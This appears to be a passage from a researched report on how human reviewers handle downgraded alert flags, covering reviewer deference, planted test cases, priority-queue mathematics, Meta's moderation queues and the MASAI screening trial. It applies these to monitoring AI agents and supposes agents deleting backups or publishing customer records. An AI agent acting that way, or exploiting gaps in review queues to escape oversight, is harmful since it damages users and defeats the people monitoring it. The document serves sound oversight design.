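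The radiologists missed more of the abnormal X-rays when the sham AI called them clear than when they read them alone. There were only four such X-rays and six radiologists, so each session produced 24 relevant readings, and the size of the effect is uncertain. But the radiologists had seen the X-rays before, which should have made them better at spotting the abnormalities.

The sham AI was right on 87% of the X-rays. Layer two is right on 4,949 of every 4,950 flags it discounts, so reviewers would have much more reason to trust it and could read for weeks without finding a mistake.

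Deference can also lead people to abandon a correct judgement. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* describes a physician who correctly identified a cancer but changed the answer after the software failed to detect it. It also describes physicians who had missed a cancer and found it because the software pointed it out. People don't defer to a system they consider unreliable. Elastic's analysts, for example, stopped reading their system's inaccurate summaries.

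Blind review, as in the legal protocol for testing discarded documents, would make reviewers defer less to layer two. The company should hide only layer two's verdict and still show reviewers the evidence behind it.

### Planted test cases

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues list several that failed, including making people wait before answering, splitting the image in two, and using an eye tracker to show people which areas they haven't looked at. Having two people search the same image has given mixed results.

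A more promising approach is to plant known targets among the items being reviewed. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds the image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies screeners when they have spotted it. Managers use the results to monitor screeners and decide who needs more training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained one. For some of the students, the researchers mixed in another 50 screens with a T and showed them the answer each time, which raised the share of screens with a target to 25%. These students found more of the original targets than the others did, without raising more false alarms.

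The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every planted target was the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, the researchers tracked students' eye movements and planted one letter four times as often as the other. Overall detection rose from 68% to 76%. The students looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, but they didn't examine more of each screen.

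So planted examples of deleted backups would probably help reviewers find real ones, but might not help them find leaked customer records. The company would need examples of every kind of problem it worries about, and it can't prepare examples of failures nobody has imagined.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. The test cases may still be useful, because double reading is a demanding standard for comparison and doubles the work.

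For 1% of the flags in the whole discounted pile to be real or planted problems, the company would need to plant about 490 test cases a day, which would take 41 hours to review. To reach the 10% that Becker and colleagues started from, it would need about 5,490 a day, which would take 457 hours. A 5% audit sample would need only about 25 test cases a day to reach 1%, which would take two hours to review, or 274 to reach 10%, which would take 23 hours.

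If the company also uses the tests to estimate its reviewers' catch rate, the estimate will probably be too high, since reviewers get better at finding the kinds of problems it plants. It should plant some kinds rarely, and compare the catch rates for common and rare ones.

Misleading reviewers about their performance has a clearer drawback. Kunar and colleagues had people without medical training search 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. Some were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the usual rate. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and they became no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In the discounted pile, every extra percentage point of false alarms would send about 495 more harmless flags a day to the next reviewer. When the researchers gave false feedback about both kinds of error, false alarms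 rose and misses didn't fall. In another of their experiments, emphasising the medical importance of the search reduced misses. A company could honestly emphasise the importance of its own reviews at almost no cost.

### Batches and separate teams

Batching similar flags would reduce the repetition that Ancker and colleagues linked to lower acceptance. Suppose the company groups its discounted flags into 990 batches of 50. If a reviewer can compare the flags in each batch in 20 minutes because they share most of their context, reading every batch would take 330 hours a day instead of 4,125.

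A reviewer may dismiss all 50 flags after reading three. This danger is similar to the one at the Illinois research centre, where one bad suppression rule could have hidden nearly all the database server alerts.

Reviewers might do better if they were asked to pick the most worrying flag in each batch for someone else to examine. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present, and this eliminated the prevalence effect. But the effect returned when other researchers followed the choice with a yes-or-no decision about the chosen item. The second reviewer would face the same difficulty, and examining the 990 chosen flags would take another 83 hours. If the first reviewers always chose correctly and no batch held two real problems, about one in 99 of the chosen flags would be real, compared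 with one in 4,950 before the selection.

Separate teams would keep the base rate at one in seven for the people who read the flags that layer two passes on. If the discounted flags went into the same queue, that rate would fall to one in 527. But the team that read only discounted flags would see almost nothing real. According to CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, people's expectations build up slowly, and long experience of how often targets appear influences them more than recent cases or predictions. Telling this team to stay alert is therefore unlikely to be enough. Rotating people between the teams might help, but a week of reading flags that are more often real may not offset months of finding almost nothing.

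The company could mix an audit sample with the passed flags and not tell reviewers which group each flag came from. With 585 passed flags and 2,475 sampled ones, about one in 36 would be real. Reviewers would be more likely to notice problems in the sample and would have no verdict to defer to. But mixing would make real problems about five times as rare for reviewers who used to read only the passed flags, and it would delay urgent ones unless the company reviewed those first.

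### Better explanations

Alahmadi and colleagues recommend alarms that explain why they were raised and include details about the organisation's systems and normal activity. This should help with benign triggers, where reviewers usually lack context. It won't necessarily make rare problems easier to notice, and a persuasive explanation of why a flag is harmless could make reviewers even more deferential.

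Analysts who reach the right verdict often can't explain it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases based on real alarms from their own workplace. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was real in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. More experienced or confident analysts did not give more accurate explanations. Some complained of missing information even though they had all the necessary tools.

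One of the alarms came from a routine scan by the company's own security software. The asset database identified the machine responsible. Without that information, the scan could look like an intruder exploring the network. Showing the database entry in the alert would save the analyst a search and give them a fact to check.

The study involved one SOC and only six cases, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But Moosmann and colleagues give a reason to be careful with the records a downgrade produces. If reviewers' written reasons are often wrong, searching them will miss some of the flags that need reopening. The system should also log searchable facts that don't depend on anyone's interpretation, such as which file an instruction came from.

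## Whether low-priority queues get read

Reviewers can recognise real problems only in the flags they open. Supporters and critics of downgrading also disagree about whether anyone gets far enough down the queue to read the downgraded flags. If nobody does, the system has suppressed those flags by delay, even though its records still list them as open.

How much downgrading helps depends on q, the share of downgraded flags that someone reviews in time. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps predict when q will stay close to 1 and when it will fall sharply.

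### Waiting behind urgent work

Under strict priority, a reviewer who finishes one flag turns to the low-priority queue only when no urgent flag is waiting. In *Priority queues*, Virtamo derives the average wait for each priority class.

An urgent flag waits for the reviewer to finish the current review, which takes R minutes on average, and then for the urgent flags already in line. If urgent work fills a share ρ₁ of the reviewer's time and the average urgent wait is W₁, clearing that line takes ρ₁ × W₁. This gives W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁. A low-priority flag also has to wait for the low-priority flags ahead of it, and for every urgent flag that arrives in the meantime, so W₂ = R + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂. Solving the two equations gives

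W₁ = R ÷ (1 − ρ₁)

W₂ = R ÷ [(1 − ρ₁) × (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- W₁ and W₂ are the average times before the reviewer opens an urgent flag and a low-priority flag.
- ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the reviewer's time that the two classes need. Each is the number of flags arriving per minute multiplied by the average minutes per review.
- R is the average time left on the review in progress when a new flag arrives, counting zero if the reviewer is free. It equals half the number of flags arriving per minute, multiplied by the average of the squared review time, added up over both classes.

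The formula assumes that there is one reviewer and that flags arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Suppose reviews take five minutes on average, with many shorter ones and a few much longer (an exponential distribution). R is then five minutes multiplied by (ρ₁ + ρ₂). In the table, urgent work always takes 80% of the reviewer's time, and the share taken by other work varies.

| Time needed for low-priority flags | Low-priority flags per eight-hour day | Average urgent wait | Average low-priority wait |
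|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 10 | 23 minutes | 4 hours |
| 15% | About 14 | 24 minutes | 8 hours |
| 19% | About 18 | 25 minutes | 41 hours |
| 20% or more | About 19 or more | 25 minutes | No limit |

These are hours of reviewing time, so 41 hours is just over five working days. Four extra flags a day raise the average wait from one working day to five, and with a fifth the queue never settles at a stable length. If every review took exactly five minutes, the waits would be half as long, but the limit would still be 20%. Several reviewers sharing a queue usually keep waits shorter, but they also fall behind once the work exceeds their combined time.

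A manager who tracked only urgent flags would have almost no warning that the low-priority queue was growing without end, because the average wait for urgent flags would rise by a minute or so.

Now suppose low-priority flags need 25% of the reviewer's time. About 24 arrive each day and the reviewer gets through 19. If the reviewer always takes the oldest first, after 100 working days the backlog is about 480 flags and a new one will wait 25 days. q is then zero for any harm that someone has to catch within a week, even though the reviewer reads 80% of the flags.

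If urgent work alone fills the reviewer's day, nobody reads the low-priority flags. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Queue with priorities* gives the general rule for an overloaded queue with fixed priorities. The top classes get full service, the class at which capacity runs out gets partial service, and every class below it gets none.

### Changing the order of the queue

A second reviewer would solve the problem in this small example. Changing the order of the work wouldn't require another reviewer, but it only moves the waiting from one class to another. Under Kleinrock's conservation law, which Virtamo also proves, if you multiply each class's average wait by its share of the reviewer's time and add up the results, the total is the same whatever the order, provided that the reviewer never sits idle while flags are waiting.

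If urgent flags take up 80% of the available review time and low-priority flags take up 15%, reading flags in order of arrival would make every flag wait 95 minutes on average. Strict priority shortens the average wait by about 71 minutes for urgent flags and lengthens it by about 380 minutes for low-priority ones. That may be a good trade, since urgent flags are more numerous here and much more likely to be real.

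A company can soften the trade by letting a flag's priority rise as it waits, which computer scientists call ageing. In the simplest version, each class gains priority at its own constant rate, and the reviewer takes whichever flag has the most. If low-priority flags gain it at one-tenth of the urgent rate, one that has waited ten hours ranks level with an urgent one that has waited one hour. Kleinrock and Finkelstein (1967), in *Time Dependent Priority Queues*, give formulas for the average waits. For two classes, the low-priority wait is

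W₂ = W ÷ [1 − ρ₁ × (1 − a)]

where W is the average wait in order of arrival and a is the low-priority rate divided by the urgent rate. The conservation law then gives the urgent wait.

| Rule, with 80% urgent and 15% low-priority work | Average urgent wait | Average low-priority wait |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 24 minutes | 7.9 hours |
| Ageing at one-tenth of the urgent rate | 49 minutes | 5.7 hours |
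| Ageing at half the urgent rate | 83 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Order of arrival | 95 minutes | 1.6 hours |

With ageing at the one-tenth rate, urgent flags wait twice as long as under strict priority, and an agent that is publishing customer records can do a lot of damage in 25 minutes. If the reviewer has more work than time, ageing makes both queues grow. This is dangerous, but it also makes the shortage visible in the queue that managers are most likely to be watching.

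Reserved capacity protects the low-priority class differently, by setting aside time that urgent work can't take. Suppose the reviewer spends one hour of every eight-hour day on low-priority flags. If a surge brought in eight hours of urgent work a day, the reviewer would still get through 12 of the 14 low-priority flags that arrive each day, instead of none. The urgent backlog would grow by 12 flags a day until the surge ended. A company that can't accept this needs separate people for the reserved work, and has to keep them on it even when the urgent queue gets long.

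Hospitals often combine priorities with deadlines. Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins (2013), in *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue*, describe the Canadian scale for emergency departments, which sorts patients into five classes. Its targets are for 95% of patients in the second most serious class to get access to treatment within 15 minutes, and 80% of those in the least urgent class within 120 minutes. Under strict priority, a hospital might treat the top classes faster than their targets require while the lowest class misses its own. Letting priority rise with waiting time can correct this. Stanford and colleagues also cite a simulation study in which rising priorities matched an emergency department's actual practice more closely than fixed ones did.

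A target for a share of patients is more informative than an average, because an average can look good even when a few patients wait a very long time. But the 20% of patients outside the target still have to be seen eventually and can complain about the wait, whereas a flag left in a queue may never be read.

A deadline also needs a rule for the flags that miss it. The rule could require someone with authority to assign an expired flag to a reviewer at once, extend its deadline, or close it unread and record the reason. Closing expired flags also keeps the remaining reviews useful, because reviewers no longer spend their days on flags that are 25 days old.

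Nobody could make those decisions one flag at a time at the volumes in the invented example. Even with ten people reading discounted flags, a manager would have to decide on the rest as a group, and the company might record each day that it closed 48,545 flags unread, including an estimated ten real problems. This is still effectively automatic closing, but somebody has seen the number and accepted it.

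### A queue for mistakes at Meta

Meta's moderation system includes a queue that reviewers may never finish. The details come from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not.

The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) concerns a January 2022 Facebook post by an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India. In it, the newspaper reported that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools for girls and women. A user began to report the post but didn't finish, which still triggered an automated check. The software sent the post to a human reviewer, who removed it for praising a terrorist organisation. When the newspaper's page administrator appealed, a second reviewer agreed with the removal.

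The post then entered a queue called High Impact False Positive Override, or HIPO, which Meta uses to find and reverse wrongful removals. Software ranks posts by the sensitivity of the topic, the chance that the removal was a mistake, the number of people likely to see the post, and who published it. Meta told the Board that it reviews these posts only where capacity allows. In mid-2022, fewer than 50 reviewers who spoke Urdu, a language with about 230 million speakers, worked on the queue, and they also did other kinds of review.

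Nobody reviewed the post while it was in the HIPO queue. Meta restored it on 25 February, five weeks after removing it, because the Board had taken up the case. By then, the administrator had spent several days under posting restrictions that Meta could not undo.

The figure of fifty reviewers doesn't establish how overloaded the queue was, because that also depends on how many posts arrived. The ranking also contributed to the failure. The Oversight Board thought that a news outlet's report on a matter of public interest should have scored high enough for review. A third reading might not have helped, since two Urdu speakers had already made the same mistake. Meta couldn't explain their mistake because it did not require moderators to record their reasons.

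The Board recommended that Meta examine whether the ranking should be more sensitive to news reporting and increase review capacity across languages. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet* classed both recommendations as "assessing feasibility". Meta said it was reviewing the ranking and planned to pool reviewers across its systems for preventing mistakes. In a later update, Meta (2023) reported that it had launched improvements to increase HIPO capacity after tests in ten languages.

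Pooling makes better use of reviewers who would otherwise be idle, but it reserves none of them for a particular queue. If the pool always serves the most urgent system first, a busy week in other systems can leave the HIPO queue with no reviewers. Neither of Meta's responses to the recommendations included a deadline for reviewing a post.

A similar failure involved a manipulated video of a protest. Meta's software flagged the video as possible misinformation, made it less visible to users outside the United States, and queued it for fact-checkers. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that the fact-checkers never reviewed it because of the "high volume of posts", and that about 100,000 people saw it. Dataconomy's *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* (2025) reports that fact-checkers in the Philippines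 had already rated similar videos false. Meta's Oversight Board agreed with leaving the video up but thought it should have carried a "High-Risk" label.

Reducing the video's visibility gave at least some protection while it waited for review. A company could similarly block an AI agent from deleting anything else until someone has read the flag on its last deletion. It could also apply one reviewer's decision to many similar flags. Meta's software can restore a removed post without another review if it matches one that moderators have already found acceptable.

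### Reports closed under a pandemic policy

The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) deals with automatic closing rather than delay. In September 2020, an Instagram user posted a cartoon with false claims about the Holocaust. Users reported it six times. Automated systems handled four of the reports, either judging the post acceptable or closing the report under rules Meta had introduced when the pandemic left it with fewer human reviewers. Those rules closed some review jobs but kept potentially high-risk reports open.

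People reviewed the other two reports and left the post up both times. One of those reviews was in May 2023, more than two years after Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. The user who made that report appealed, and the software closed the appeal under the pandemic rules, which were still in force three years after the pandemic began. The user then appealed to the Board, and Meta removed the post after the Board selected the case.

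For the people affected, this looks much like the Taliban case, since the original mistake stood until outsiders intervened. But closing the appeal at least ended Meta's own process, and the user could take the case further, whereas a flag waiting in a queue with no deadline never produces a decision anyone can contest.

The Board asked Meta to measure how accurately it enforces the ban on Holocaust denial, and to confirm publicly whether it had ended all the pandemic rules. In its *Holocaust Denial Post*, Meta agreed to analyse its accuracy in selected markets and share the results with the Board. It also said that it no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic shortage. The software had kept its pandemic label because the label would have been technically difficult to change, but Meta had since reconfigured the software.

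That answer is less conclusive than it seems, because the software that closed appeals during the pandemic still acts on some appeals. Users now receive a message describing the result as a standard decision by Meta's technology. A temporary response to a staff shortage has become part of normal operations, much like the alarm settings at Guam, which nobody was responsible for ending.

In a June 2026 decision about a disabled Instagram account, the Oversight Board (2026) advised social media companies to let users give written reasons for an appeal and to prioritise human review in edge cases. It has not asked for a person to review everything. Following this advice would improve the order of the queue, but edge cases can still wait indefinitely if there are more of them than reviewers can handle.

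### A breast-screening trial with fewer readings

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial was a large randomised test of giving low-risk cases less attention. In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial compared this practice with a system in which AI determined how many radiologists would read each scan. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women were screened with AI and 52,872 without.

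The AI scored each scan in its group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and they found 29% more cancers without more false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. If workload means the number of readings, each scan was read about 1.1 times on average instead of twice.

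Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the system misses fewer, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The final results, dated 31 January 2026 in HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

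epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women and 93. The ratio between the rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. So the AI system might have reduced interval cancers by a third or increased them by almost a fifth. The headline that it "cuts" them by 12% goes too far, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

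MASAI is good evidence for downgrading cases when enough staff are available to read them. One radiologist, instead of two, read each scan with a low score, and the programme had a radiologist available to do so. No scan sat in a queue until someone had time, and the AI could not close one. The nearest equivalent in the invented example would be for one person to read each discounted flag and two people to read each flag that layer two passes on. That would take more than 4,200 hours a day, an expense most companies are trying to avoid.

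The AI in the trial also helped radiologists detect cancers, so the results don't isolate the effect of the sorting. Better readings may have made up for any harm from having fewer of them. A company that copied only the sorting might get worse results.

Letting AI clear scans that no person reads would be suppression, and MASAI provides no direct evidence about whether that is safe. Researchers can study it in a simulation or a trial. In a simulation, they run the AI on old scans that radiologists have already read and count the known cancers it would have cleared. This is quick and puts no patient at risk, but it can't show how radiologists would perform on the remaining scans once cancers became more common among them. In a trial, no person would read the low-risk scans in one group, and researchers would compare interval cancers between the groups. Good simulation results can justify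 such a trial, but the trial would still be needed.

Interval cancers also have the advantage of coming to light without anyone rereading the scan. Some AI agent failures come to light without a review too, as when somebody needs a backup that an agent has deleted. But a company may never trace stolen customer records to the run that leaked them, so it can't count on later events to reveal what it missed.

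### What a guarantee has to specify

A promise to review every downgraded flag "when capacity allows" is compatible with never reviewing any of them. The promise is meaningful only if it specifies how many reviewers will do the work, how soon, and what happens to the flags they don't reach.

The company can't meet any review deadline without enough reviewers. The narrower guarantee, for discounted flags on irreversible actions, covers about 990 flags a day. Ten people can read 960, so the backlog grows by 30 flags a day. After 250 working days it reaches 7,500, and a new flag waits almost eight days. Eleven people can read 1,056 a day, which is enough only if none of them is ill or on holiday. The company therefore needs at least twelve, and they can't also be the people it calls on when urgent flags pile up.

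For flags about deleted backups, the company might promise that someone will review 95% within one working day and the rest within three. It should then publish the share reviewed on time, because the number of open flags doesn't show how long they have waited. A review done on time can still be wrong, since reviewers may miss problems they rarely see.

When the deadline passes, the flag should go to someone who can add reviewers or reduce the workload, and the record should show what that person decided. If flags expire faster than anyone can decide on them, the company needs a response that doesn't rely on more reading. It could, for example, suspend the agents' permission to delete backups whenever more than 100 flags about deletions are overdue. That would reduce the number of new flags and limit the damage while the reviewers catch up.
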